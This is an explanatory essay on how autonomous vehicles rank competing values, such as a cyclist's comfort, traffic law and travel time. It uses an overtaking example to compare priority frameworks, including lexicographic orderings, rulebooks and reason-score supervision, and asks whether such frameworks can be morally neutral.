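# Who should decide the ethical priorities of autonomous vehicles, and how stakeholders could decide them together

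## The moral choices in a vehicle's driving and the question of who makes them

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or bus in which software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver, at least on some roads and in some conditions. The software should keep people safe, obey traffic law, give passengers a comfortable ride and get them to their destination in reasonable time. These aims are usually compatible, but when they conflict, one has to give way, and people disagree about which one it should be and who should decide.

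Suppose an autonomous vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a solid centre line, which vehicles may not cross. The cyclist is riding at about half the vehicle's speed, and the oncoming lane is empty. The vehicle can keep following, pass closely within its own lane, or cross the line to leave more room. Assume that none of these options causes a collision, so the need to avoid a crash doesn't determine which one to choose.

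Each option still has a drawback. Following the cyclist delays the passenger and the drivers behind, and having a car close behind may bother the cyclist. Passing closely avoids the delay without crossing the line, but it can frighten the cyclist and, on a wet road, soak them. Passing widely suits both the cyclist and the passenger, but it breaks the law.

A vehicle's sensors and its model of how things move can supply the width of the lane, the cyclist's speed, the seconds a pass would take and the clearance it would leave. Better sensors would make those numbers more exact, but they wouldn't determine how to weigh a passenger's minutes against a cyclist's fright, or either of these against a traffic rule. *How Driverless Cars Think* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), by two Carnegie Mellon philosophy professors, makes the general point with safety and legality. A vehicle can always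 drive as safely as possible, or always follow the law, but it can't always do both, because the safest course may be illegal when the surrounding traffic is speeding. The professors argue that the technology leaves this choice open, so the developer has to make it, and that more than one answer is defensible.

The developer cannot avoid the choice either. Software that always follows the cyclist puts the law and the cyclist's clearance ahead of the passenger's time. Passing closely puts time and the law ahead of the cyclist's ease, and passing widely puts time and the cyclist's ease ahead of the law. Even if the developer never wrote these priorities down, the vehicle will still act on some version of them. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford mechanical engineer who has worked on the problem with Ford, makes the same point about unavoidable collisions in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving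 Cars* (2023), where he says that the vehicle will behave in some way, whether somebody designed that behaviour or it emerged from the programmed rules.

Software that learns from recordings of human drivers adopts those drivers' priorities, which are unlikely to be neutral. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich cites research from Portland in which black pedestrians had to wait for twice as many cars to pass as white pedestrians did before they could cross.

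People who work on these vehicles disagree about whether the vehicle should overtake the cyclist. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 experts a video of almost exactly this scene, with solid double yellow lines, an empty oncoming lane and a passenger who had an important meeting to reach. Only the expert in automated vehicle law said that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said that it should cross the lines to overtake, because a crawling vehicle frustrates its passengers, holds up traffic, makes the cyclist nervous and may create other risks.

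The interviewers asked what the road users would do next, and some of the experts said what the vehicle *should* do without being asked directly, so their opinions should not be read as a vote. The analysis also sorted the answers only into following and overtaking, so the close pass does not appear in it. The more telling result is that an appeal to safety settles little, since one expert gave safety as the reason to stay behind and another gave it as a reason to overtake.

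Gerdes disagrees with those who would overtake. On his account, drivers already have a social contract, set out in traffic law and the courts' interpretation of it, under which a vehicle may break the traffic code only when it must do so to avoid a collision. In his example, a vehicle may cross a double yellow line if that is necessary to avoid hitting a cyclist. No collision threatens in the scene above, so his rule forbids the wide pass. The rule is clear on this point, and it has the attraction that legislatures and courts, rather than engineers, did the ranking. But the vehicle must still either wait or pass closely, and the rule decides between those only if the duty of care to a cyclist specifies a passing distance. The law also differs between countries. One of the experts in the study by Suryana and colleagues said that in the UK the vehicle could legally overtake a cyclist who was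 riding at under 10 mph.

### Why the everyday overtake matters more than the rare crash

Early debate about the ethics of autonomous vehicles was mostly about the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In its familiar form, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the vehicle version, a car can't avoid a crash, and the question is whom its software should choose to hit.

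The focus on trolley problems is easy to understand. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, describe popular science media full of articles asking whether your car should kill you to save others. Himmelreich, in Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, says that philosophers often took their agenda from that public discussion. They also already had the tools to analyze such dilemmas. When Himmelreich began working with engineers at Stanford, he expected to discuss whose life a car should save, which he knew how to think about, and was surprised that the lab meetings were about how a car should approach a crosswalk. A choice between two clear outcomes also makes a good survey question, as the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, later showed. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*,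 say that accident scenarios have dominated both public and academic discussion. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) still treats every junction where a collision is imminent as a trolley problem in some form.

Actual driving rarely looks like that. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) restates the 2016 objections of the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids that a driver doesn't know the outcomes for certain, that the situation develops over time rather than arriving as a sudden choice between two options, and that the task is to manage probabilities of harm. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) adds that classical moral dilemmas are rare in everyday traffic but trade-offs among values are common. In its example, when one truck overtakes another on a motorway, the slower truck may ease off to keep traffic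 flowing, even though this delays its own delivery and no regulation requires it.

Routine choices also matter because a developer's choice goes into every vehicle that runs the software, whereas a human driver who hesitates behind a cyclist affects one stretch of road for a few minutes. As Himmelreich puts it in Smithsonian magazine, "Algorithms become policy". Routine choices also help determine how often emergencies happen. He points out that any car moving faster than walking pace can't avoid hitting a child who runs into the road at the last second, and that walking pace is far too slow for people who need to get anywhere. Whoever sets the speed for a residential street therefore decides how much risk children will bear to shorten other people's trips. The cyclist example assumes there is no risk of injury, to show that values conflict even when nobody gets hurt, but a real overtake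 carries some risk.

Vehicles that drive enough miles will presumably still face something like the crash dilemma, and Gerdes thinks it fair to ask what a vehicle would do then, although he rejects the idea of software that weighs one life against another. The case for starting with routine driving rests on how traffic works and how software spreads through a fleet, so one can accept it without counting the harms on each side. Even if everybody agreed on whom a vehicle should hit, developers would still have to decide how much room to leave a cyclist.

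### The basic concepts

In this field, a *value* is something people think is worth protecting or pursuing, such as safety, comfort, legality or a short journey. Rakow and colleagues define a *value conflict* as a situation in which every available option compromises some relevant value, as in the cyclist scene. A *priority ordering* ranks values or goals and so determines which gives way when the vehicle can't satisfy them all. Charisi and colleagues describe a simple example from research on robots, an "ethical policy" that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". The software checks which principles each possible action would violate and picks the least unethical action by that ranking.

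A *descriptive* statement reports how things are, and a *normative* statement concerns how they ought to be or what matters. "The cyclist is riding at half the vehicle's speed" is descriptive. So are "the law forbids crossing this line" and "most people in this town would cross it", even though they are about rules or opinions. "The vehicle ought to wait" is normative. It does not follow from descriptive statements alone, but requires a normative premise, such as that vehicles ought to obey the law here. The experts who watched the video had little trouble keeping the two apart. Some predicted that the vehicle would follow the cyclist because its makers program such vehicles to obey traffic rules, but making that prediction does not by itself mean endorsing the programming.

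A *stakeholder* is anyone who is affected by the vehicle's behaviour or has to answer for it. In the scene, the stakeholders include the cyclist, the passenger, the drivers behind, the company that runs the service, the developer and the authority that painted the line. It is easy to leave someone off this list. Charisi and colleagues observe that a machine has no motive of its own to behave ethically, so the motive has to come from other actors. They sort these actors into designers, users and regulators, which leaves out the cyclist.

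Engineers limit what a vehicle must cope with by defining its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which its driving system is designed to function. The glossary entry in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016. The conditions can include geography, time of day, weather and road features. According to guidance from the University of York, if the conditions stop holding, the vehicle should reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by putting itself in a condition of minimum risk. An operational design domain defines where and when a vehicle may drive itself, but it can cover every road with a solid centre line without specifying what the vehicle should do behind a cyclist. Rakow and colleagues therefore want to attach a ranking of goals to it.

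Priorities can enter a vehicle's driving at different times. *Design time* is when developers build and test the software. Suppose close passes upset cyclists and the software cannot detect this. Rakow and colleagues list three repairs: improve the vehicle's perception so that it recognises signs of discomfort, disable close passes altogether, or relax the travel-time goal and prioritise larger gaps. Developers would make any of these repairs long before the vehicle meets a particular cyclist. *Deployment* is when an operator starts a service in a particular place, with its own roads, laws and cycling habits. *Running time* is the journey itself, when the software has a few seconds to follow or pass. Nobody can consult the neighbourhood in those seconds, so the vehicle has to apply a ranking that was set earlier.

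### Who takes the decision, and who sets the values

In *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), Virginia Dignum, then a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, separates the question of who makes the decision from the question of who sets the values. People tend to conflate the two. She illustrates the distinction with the trolley problem, but it works at least as well for the cyclist. She gives four answers to the first question and compares them partly by *accountability*, which covers answerability, blame and liability, and *responsibility*, which means being in charge or being the cause of what happens.

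Under *human control*, a person decides. That person might supervise an automatic system, or the system might watch over the person and step in. Both accountability and responsibility then pass to the user, which is reasonable only if the user knows enough about the situation when deciding. Dignum makes that shared awareness a design requirement. Several experts in the study by Suryana and colleagues expected the cyclist scene to end this way, with an impatient passenger taking the wheel. In a taxi without a steering wheel, the passenger couldn't do this, and the decision would fall to a remote operator or back to the software.

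*Regulation*, in Dignum's sense, goes beyond traffic law by building the decision into the surroundings so that the vehicle never faces the dilemma, as on a smart highway where the road infrastructure controls the cars. Similarly, a separate cycle track would remove the conflict between cars and cyclists, whereas a painted line forbids crossing without preventing it. Accountability and responsibility lie with institutions, which can do their moral reasoning in advance and without hurry. This approach is limited because someone has to build the track, and most roads don't have one.

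*Artificial moral agents* are systems that evaluate the moral consequences of their own actions and can explain their behaviour in moral terms. Dignum gives two different accounts of their accountability. In her discussion, she describes the algorithmic approach as responsible but not accountable, since one can identify the machine as the cause of the decision even if its algorithms can't explain or answer for it. In her summary table, she describes the same kind of system as accountable "by explanation". The two accounts are consistent only if explaining a decision is enough for accountability, and her own definition requires more. A vehicle may be able to output its reasons for passing a cyclist so closely, but it can't pay damages.

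The remaining answer is *random choice*. The reasoning is that if both options are wrong, it may be better not to choose deliberately. Dignum holds that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible in this case. This seems to overlook that somebody decided to have the vehicle choose at random, and somebody decided which options it could choose from. If the close pass was one of them, the cyclist has a complaint against the person who included it, whichever option the vehicle selected.

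Deciding who makes the choices does not settle whose values should count. A passenger who takes the wheel may prioritise getting to a meeting on time, a highway authority has its own priorities, and an artificial moral agent uses a ranking that its makers supplied or let it learn. Dignum cites the psychologist Shalom Schwartz for the finding that cultures share much the same values but rank them differently. The ranking affects how the vehicle drives, since one that favours the passenger's pleasure tends to protect the passenger, while one that favours benevolence may protect pedestrians instead. Dignum suggests asking the community, through crowd-sourcing or direct democracy, but warns that what people accept may still be morally wrong.

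Her distinction suggests a division of labour in which engineers build machinery that takes in a situation and a ranking and returns an action, while somebody else provides the ranking. The engineers would then not have to decide how much weight to give a cyclist's peace of mind. This leaves open whether they can build the machinery without making moral choices themselves, and who should provide the ranking.

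## How a framework reasons with priorities it is given

Researchers usually call the system that uses priorities to choose a vehicle's action a *framework*. It needs three inputs: the actions open to the vehicle, the software's estimate of the situation on the road, and a ranking of goals. It predicts the outcome of each action, compares the predictions using the ranking, and returns one action. The ranking is a set of *given priorities*, meaning that the framework uses them without justifying them.

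### One set of scores and six orderings

Suppose that in the cyclist scene, the software scores each action by how badly it would violate three goals, with 0 meaning no violation and higher numbers meaning worse ones. The scores below are invented, but they reflect each option's drawbacks.

| Action | Cyclist's comfort | Law | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Close pass | 3 | 0 | 0 |
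| Wide pass | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A simple way to apply a ranking to these scores is a *lexicographic ordering*, which works like alphabetical order. The framework first compares the actions on the top goal and keeps those with the lowest score. It compares them on the second goal only if several tie on the first, and on the third only if they still tie. With law first, comfort second and travel time third, the framework eliminates the wide pass on law, then chooses following over the close pass because its comfort score is lower (1 versus 3). It never compares travel times, although following is by far the slowest option.

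There are six ways to rank three goals:

| Ordering, highest first | Left after the first goal | Goal that decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, law, time | Wide pass | Comfort | Wide pass |
| Comfort, time, law | Wide pass | Comfort | Wide pass |
| Law, comfort, time | Following, close pass | Comfort | Following |
| Law, time, comfort | Following, close pass | Time | Close pass |
| Time, comfort, law | Close pass, wide pass | Comfort | Wide pass |
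| Time, law, comfort | Close pass, wide pass | Law | Close pass |

Following wins under one of the six orderings, the close pass under two and the wide pass under three. The scores and the procedure stayed the same, so the ranking of priorities accounts for all of the difference. The counts don't support choosing the wide pass, because nobody has shown that the six orderings are equally reasonable.

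The table also shows which disagreements matter. If the cyclist's comfort ranks above the law, the vehicle passes widely, regardless of where travel time ranks. If the law ranks above comfort, the vehicle follows when comfort ranks above travel time and passes closely when it doesn't. Once people agree on how comfort ranks against the law and against travel time, they don't need to agree on how those two rank against each other, at least on this road.

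A lexicographic ordering ignores how large the differences are. If following scored 300 on travel time instead of 3, every result would be the same. A weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, would change. But even a tiny difference can decide the result where scores would otherwise tie. Suppose the wide pass takes half a second longer than the close one, and the software scores that as 0.1. Both orderings that put travel time first would then choose the close pass to save half a second, however much it frightens the cyclist. Developers can treat differences below a threshold as ties, but they then have to choose the threshold.

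### What makes a situation a conflict

The scores describe a conflict because no action is at least as good as the others in every column. Rakow and colleagues use a more general account of conflict from *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019). This account builds on the peace researcher Johan Galtung's theory that a conflict involves opposing actions, incompatible goals and inconsistent beliefs. Each road user is therefore an *agent* with a set of actions, a prioritised list of goals, and beliefs that may be false.

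The model represents beliefs as *possible worlds*, the states of the road that fit some consistent part of the agent's evidence. In the paper's running example, car A is heading for an obstacle on a two-lane highway while car B comes up behind in the next lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates that B is slow, so A has to consider both kinds of world. A *strategy* determines A's actions from what it has believed so far, and a *winning* strategy achieves A's goals in every world it considers possible. If A's only goal is to drive slowly and comfortably, it can stay in its lane until B has gone by, whether B is fast or slow. But if its goal is to change lanes behind a fast B or in front of a slow one, no single strategy works in both worlds.

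Under Damm and colleagues' definition, two agents, A and B, that both know everything relevant are in conflict when A could achieve all its goals if B did what A asked, B could achieve all its goals if A did what B asked, and the two sets of goals can't be achieved together. Rakow and colleagues summarise the idea more loosely, as a situation in which no available strategy clearly outperforms the others given the agent's beliefs. Their version also fits a single vehicle whose own goals conflict, whereas the first requires two agents with competing goals.

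The cyclist scene is partly of the second kind, since nobody on the road represents the law. Rakow and colleagues therefore add an imaginary agent, E, whose goals are the moral and social obligations the vehicle is supposed to have taken on. The vehicle's conflict between punctuality and legality then becomes a conflict with E. Unlike another driver, E can't get in the way, so the vehicle can always disregard it. They leave open how often it may do so before it counts as misaligned. For now, they suggest measurable patterns, such as putting environmental concerns ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled.

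The model records the true state of the road alongside each agent's beliefs, so an agent can miss a real conflict or believe in one that doesn't exist. Rakow and colleagues' vehicle that can't detect cyclists' discomfort is in a real conflict that its software doesn't represent. The reverse could happen in a country where a vehicle may cross the line to pass a cyclist riding at under 10 mph. If the software misjudges a speed of 9 mph as 12, it scores the wide pass at 2 on the law when the true score is 0. With the correct speed, the wide pass scores 0 on everything, so there is no conflict and the ranking doesn't matter.

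Designers can also change what the vehicle can do or what it is trying to achieve. Rakow and colleagues list three repairs for close passes, one for each part of the model: better perception changes beliefs, disabling the manoeuvre changes behaviour, and relaxing the travel-time goal changes goals. They conclude that adjusting any one of these can remove the conflict. That seems doubtful for beliefs. A sensor that recognises a frightened cyclist lets the vehicle detect the conflict, but the vehicle still needs a better option. Disabling close passes works in their example because the only goals are time and comfort, and a wide pass satisfies both. If obeying the law is also a goal, the vehicle still has to choose between waiting and crossing the line.

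Changing goals alone doesn't quite work here either. If a delay of this length no longer counts as a violation, following the cyclist scores 1, 0, 0, which is better than the close pass but still worse for the cyclist than the wide pass. If the vehicle also drops back far enough not to bother the cyclist, following scores 0 on everything. The passenger is just as late as before, but someone has decided that the delay is acceptable.

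For agents that can communicate, Damm and colleagues propose four steps, each requiring more cooperation and less privacy than the last. The agents first share what they observe, so B might tell A that it really is fast. They then share plans, such as whether B is about to brake, and after that goals, which the other agent may agree to adopt. They negotiate over which goals to sacrifice only if the first three steps fail. A function in the model then scores each combination of goals, and the agents choose the highest-scoring combination they can achieve together. In the paper's example, both cars keep the goal of avoiding a collision, and B goes fast while A waits, because B is in the fast lane.

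The framework receives its priorities through that function. Damm and colleagues note that the function has to reflect morality and law, but they don't derive its values from either. An autonomous vehicle behind a cyclist will often have to apply the priorities without sharing information first, because the cyclist has no radio link to it.

### Ranked principles and formal proof

The conflict model is good at finding the source of a conflict. An older approach starts from a ranking of ethical principles and tries to prove that the software obeys it. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster developed this approach in 2016 for uncrewed aircraft, and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates its definitions. An *ethical principle* names something the agent considers unethical to cause or allow. An ethical policy ranks these principles in a total order, meaning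 that any two can be compared, though they may tie. The agent prefers plans that violate fewer and less serious principles.

In their example, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The policy ranks harming people as the gravest violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The landing sites that may be available are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. Landing in the empty field violates nothing, while landing on the road or near the power lines risks damage to property. The researchers used *model checking*, a technique that explores every possible run of a program to test whether a stated property always holds. They checked every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would use the road only if no empty field was available.

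Testing a few hundred landings could not give that kind of assurance. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the proof shows that the agent never carries out a plan labelled unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it chooses the least unethical one. But another part of the system attaches those labels, and the proof assumes they are correct.

In the cyclist example, the labels matter as much as the ranking. A principle here is either violated or not, so the software can't record that following bothers the cyclist a little and a close pass bothers them a lot. If the labeller ignores the small bother, following violates only punctuality, the close pass only comfort and the wide pass only the law. Each action is then chosen under two of the six orderings. If the labeller counts the small bother, following violates both comfort and punctuality, while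 the close pass violates only comfort, so following is not chosen under any ordering. A stakeholder who ranked law first, comfort second and punctuality third, hoping the vehicle would wait, would get a close pass.

The original system may not have applied its policy when stuck behind a cyclist. Ethan, the agent described in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), evaluated the ethics of plans only in exceptional circumstances. Its reasoning in normal circumstances was assumed to be ethical already, because developers had tested or verified it beforehand. That makes sense for an aircraft that needs to land in a hurry, but a road vehicle would have to apply its policy much more often, because being stuck behind a cyclist is a normal circumstance.

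### Rulebooks and partial rankings

Rulebooks account for how large a violation is and don't require anyone to rank every rule against every other. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A *rule* is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. An outcome includes the movements of the vehicle and everyone else on the road. A rule against exceeding 45 km/h might measure how long the car was over the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No outcome is ruled out in advance, because the vehicle has to choose one even when every option is bad.

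A *rulebook* ranks rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranking rule. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable and the developer may choose either. If the rulebook ranks all the rules in a single list, the result is the lexicographic ordering.

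Suppose a city agrees that comfort and law both matter more than travel time but can't agree on how to rank them against each other. Following does worse than the close pass on time but better on comfort, which ranks higher, so following is better. The wide pass is incomparable with both following and the close pass, because in each pair one option is better on law and the other on comfort. The city can therefore rule out the close pass without deciding how to rank comfort against law, which is useful if that decision takes years.

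Censi and colleagues tested a very similar case on the planning software for nuTonomy's Renault Zoe research car, with a parked vehicle in place of the cyclist. When staying in lane ranked above leaving clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the parked vehicle. When they reversed the ranking, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room.

In their collision experiment, two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car moving at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. With a single rule against all collisions, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gives it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those that somebody else causes, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way, at a higher expected speed. The planner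 carries out either priority equally well, even when avoiding blame means a harder crash.

The paper also proves that developers can change a rulebook in three ways without reversing any strict preference it produced. They can rank two previously unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank by a method such as a weighted sum, or add a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore issue a short partial ranking and let manufacturers complete it in these ways without overturning it. The guarantee doesn't cover a new rule inserted in the middle. If a town adds a rule against splashing cyclists and ranks it above travel time, it may change results that earlier consultations had settled.

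How far this approach scales is uncertain. Censi and colleagues report about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code for a limited operating area, and estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They consider every priority among those groups open to discussion except human safety at the top, and say engineers should not choose the important ones. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that rulebooks handle the hierarchy while the vehicle is driving but require developers to document it explicitly at design time.

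### Reason scores and minimum thresholds

Another approach scores how satisfied each person is instead of how badly each rule is broken. It comes from work on *meaningful human control*, the idea that an automated system's behaviour should respond to the reasons of the people involved. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a vehicle behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The model includes a policymaker who wants compliance, a cyclist who wants safety and comfort, and a driver who wants to arrive quickly. Each has a score from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 1 (fully satisfied).

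| Person | When the score is 1 | How it falls otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The vehicle is on its own side of the centre line | e^(−0.2x), at x metres over the line |
| Cyclist | The vehicle is more than 8 metres away | e^(−0.2(8 − d)) at a distance of d metres, multiplied by e^(−0.2(t − 5)) once it has spent t seconds that close and t exceeds 5 |
| Driver | The vehicle is more than 12 metres from the cyclist, or has spent under 10 seconds within that distance | e^(−0.2(t − 10)), after t seconds within 12 metres |

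If any score drops below 0.7, the software looks for a new path. In the simulation, a standard controller without this supervision stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With supervision, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, so the vehicle briefly entered the oncoming lane to overtake the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the overtake and then recovered.

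The thresholds only triggered replanning; they did not determine that the vehicle would overtake. During replanning, the software can reduce the penalty for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit, which makes the overtake available. Suryana and colleagues say that the trigger doesn't resolve value conflicts, and they leave choosing among the alternatives to future work. The priority of time over law in this run therefore comes from the replanning settings.

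The formulas have odd consequences. At a threshold of 0.7, a vehicle can be almost 1.8 metres over the centre line before the policymaker's score causes a replan. The cyclist's score falls below 0.7 whenever the vehicle is within about 6.2 metres, so no overtake on an ordinary two-lane road can keep everyone's score above the threshold. The driver's score measures time spent close to the cyclist, not delay, so a vehicle that trailed the cyclist at 13 metres for the whole journey would get a perfect score of 1 from all three people even if it arrived very late.

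The companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), covers how to choose among possible paths. For each path, the method averages each person's score over the path, multiplies it by that person's weight and adds up the results. In the example, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic, and the car can follow or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and following scored lowest. Other weights favoured the large gap or following, and small changes in the weights could change which path scored highest.

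Passing with a small gap probably wins partly because the software averages each person's score over time. A pass that frightens the cyclist for two seconds has little effect on a long average, while following the cyclist lowers the driver's score for as long as it continues. If the software used each person's worst moment instead, a narrow pass would score much worse, though the paper doesn't test this.

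Suryana and colleagues multiply the total by a *balance function* to keep anyone from being ignored. The function equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 when somebody has no weight. Because it depends only on the weights, it multiplies every path's score by the same number. A low value can therefore show that the weights are lopsided, but the function can't change which path ranks first as long as everyone has some weight.

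### Predicting, checking and explaining the choice

These approaches represent priorities differently, but all of them let people read and change the priorities, which makes the vehicle's behaviour easier to predict. Anyone with the score table can work out what the vehicle will do under all six orderings before it encounters a cyclist, although the prediction is only as reliable as the scores. Charisi and colleagues give a similar reason for favouring explicit rules in limited domains where designers can anticipate the situations. The ethical theory is fixed before the system goes into use, so there is time to examine it. The weakness they identify is that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into the discrete facts that such rules need.

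Explicit priorities also allow people to check separately whether the software does what its specification requires (*verification*) and whether the specification was the right one (*validation*). Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that worked near a person and followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans before obeying orders and obeying orders before self-preservation. Model checking covered every way in which two or three candidate tasks could compare under those laws. It confirmed that the robot chose a task that violated the third law only when every alternative violated the first or second. This verified that the robot implemented the ranking correctly, but the same check could succeed for a bad ranking. *Formal Raising* (2026) likewise describes the proof in the 2016 work as establishing only that the agent selects the most ethical plan according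 to a specified policy.

Dennis and Fisher argue against relying on stakeholders to validate priorities by reading them and signing them off. Their example is a smart home that they had helped to build. The house followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology under which, among other conditions, a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. Its designers gave the residents' safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people needed light to see their way out. Switching on the lights counted as a bad effect that was the means to a good one, so the house did not evacuate the residents. The designers had not foreseen this, although each value looked sensible.

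The cyclist case has a milder version of the same problem. With the scores above, "Obey the law, then be punctual, then keep other people comfortable" makes the vehicle squeeze past the cyclist, even though the ordering sounds responsible and a committee might well approve it. Stakeholders are more likely to notice this if they see the resulting manoeuvre as well as the list. Dennis and Fisher therefore test specific scenarios in which people already agree on the right answer, such as evacuating a burning house at any hour, and Rakow and colleagues propose using the conflicts their model generates as test cases.

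A lexicographic ordering also helps a vehicle explain its decisions. Rakow and colleagues suggest a template in which the vehicle reports what it tried to do, for which goal, how it perceived the situation, and what another road user did that prevented it. With the ordering, the vehicle can also report which goal decided its choice. If a vehicle that ranks law first, then time, then comfort made a close pass, the explanation is that passing closely and following were both legal, and passing was faster.

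A cyclist who gets that explanation can object in two ways. They can say that the score was wrong, perhaps because the software didn't detect the wet road and underestimated how unpleasant the pass would be. That complaint is for the engineers. Or they can accept every score but object that their comfort should not have been ranked last. The engineers can show them where the ranking is in the software, but whoever supplied it has to give the reasons for it.

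## Whether such a framework can avoid taking a moral position

The designers of these frameworks tend to leave the ranking to others. Damm and colleagues assume that a function for weighing the goals already exists. In the simulation by Suryana and colleagues, equal weights favoured an illegal overtake. The researchers wrote that their framework doesn't endorse such violations and only reveals tensions that appear once concerns other than the law count. Remarks like these suggest a more general idea, the *neutrality claim*, that a framework that only describes reasoning from given priorities makes no *normative commitment*, meaning that it takes no position on what anyone ought to do or on what matters.

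The claim that the framework takes no moral position is strongest if all its results are conditionals, such as "if an agent had these priorities, it would leave the cyclist plenty of room", rather than prescriptions such as "the vehicle ought to leave the cyclist plenty of room". Someone who thinks the law should always come before a cyclist's comfort can accept the conditional, just as someone who eats pork can agree about what the kosher rules forbid.

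This defence draws on the distinction between facts and values. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, calls the distinction a core precept of modern philosophy. He uses it to argue that software can't learn what it ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because people may be mistaken. The neutrality claim instead uses the distinction to defend the framework, on the grounds that if descriptive statements alone never imply an "ought", a framework that contains only descriptive statements can't imply what anyone ought to do.

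In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber based his ideal of value-free inquiry on this gap. He thought that a scholar could work out which means serve an end, which other ends they would compromise, and whether a person's aims are consistent, but not which ends anyone should choose. An engineer who shows a committee that ranking "law, then punctuality, then comfort" leads to a close pass is doing the kind of work Weber thought a scholar could do. Weber also accepted that values guide what scholars choose to study, so researchers may study cyclists' comfort because they care about cyclists and still report value-free findings.

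The claim that such a framework is morally neutral can mean that its if-then statements are true whatever one values, that it can express every reasonable moral view, or that putting it in a vehicle commits nobody to a moral position. An argument for one of these may not support the others.

### One ranking can produce any of the three actions

The conditionals seem less neutral when they are written out in full. For example, the ranking could be law, then comfort, then time, with the scores used earlier for the cyclist scene. Following scores 1 on comfort and 3 on time, the close pass scores 3 on comfort, the wide pass scores 2 on law, and every other score is 0. The vehicle follows the cyclist under a lexicographic ordering.

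A weighted sum instead picks the action with the lowest total. It keeps the same ranking as long as law has the largest weight and time the smallest.

| Weights for law, comfort, time | Following | Close pass | Wide pass | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | Wide pass |
| 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Close pass |
| 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Following |

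With weights of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the vehicle breaks the law even though the law ranks first. These weights reverse the lexicographic order of the three actions. In the other two rows, the same ranking leads the vehicle to pass closely or to follow. The ranking "law, comfort, time" is therefore compatible with every action available to the vehicle.

A ranking doesn't show how far apart its items are, so weights as close as 1.2 and 1.0 can still express one, however slight the difference may seem. Some people who put the law first mean that no amount of saved time justifies crossing the line, while others mean that an illegal manoeuvre is somewhat worse than a comparable delay, so that a long enough delay would justify it.

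Moral philosophers have long argued about this difference. Gabriel writes that Ronald Dworkin sees rights as trumps against claims about general utility, while Robert Nozick sees them as constraints on otherwise optimal action. A lexicographic ordering treats its top goal somewhat like such a right, whereas under a weighted sum, large enough gains on other goals can outweigh a loss on any one goal. A developer who picks one of these rules takes a side in that argument, at least for this vehicle.

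A weighted sum also needs a common scale, and the ranking doesn't supply one. If the developer doubles all the law scores, so that the wide pass scores 4 instead of 2, its total with the weights in the top row rises to 4.8 and the close pass wins. The lexicographic result stays the same, because that rule never compares a unit of illegality with a unit of discomfort.

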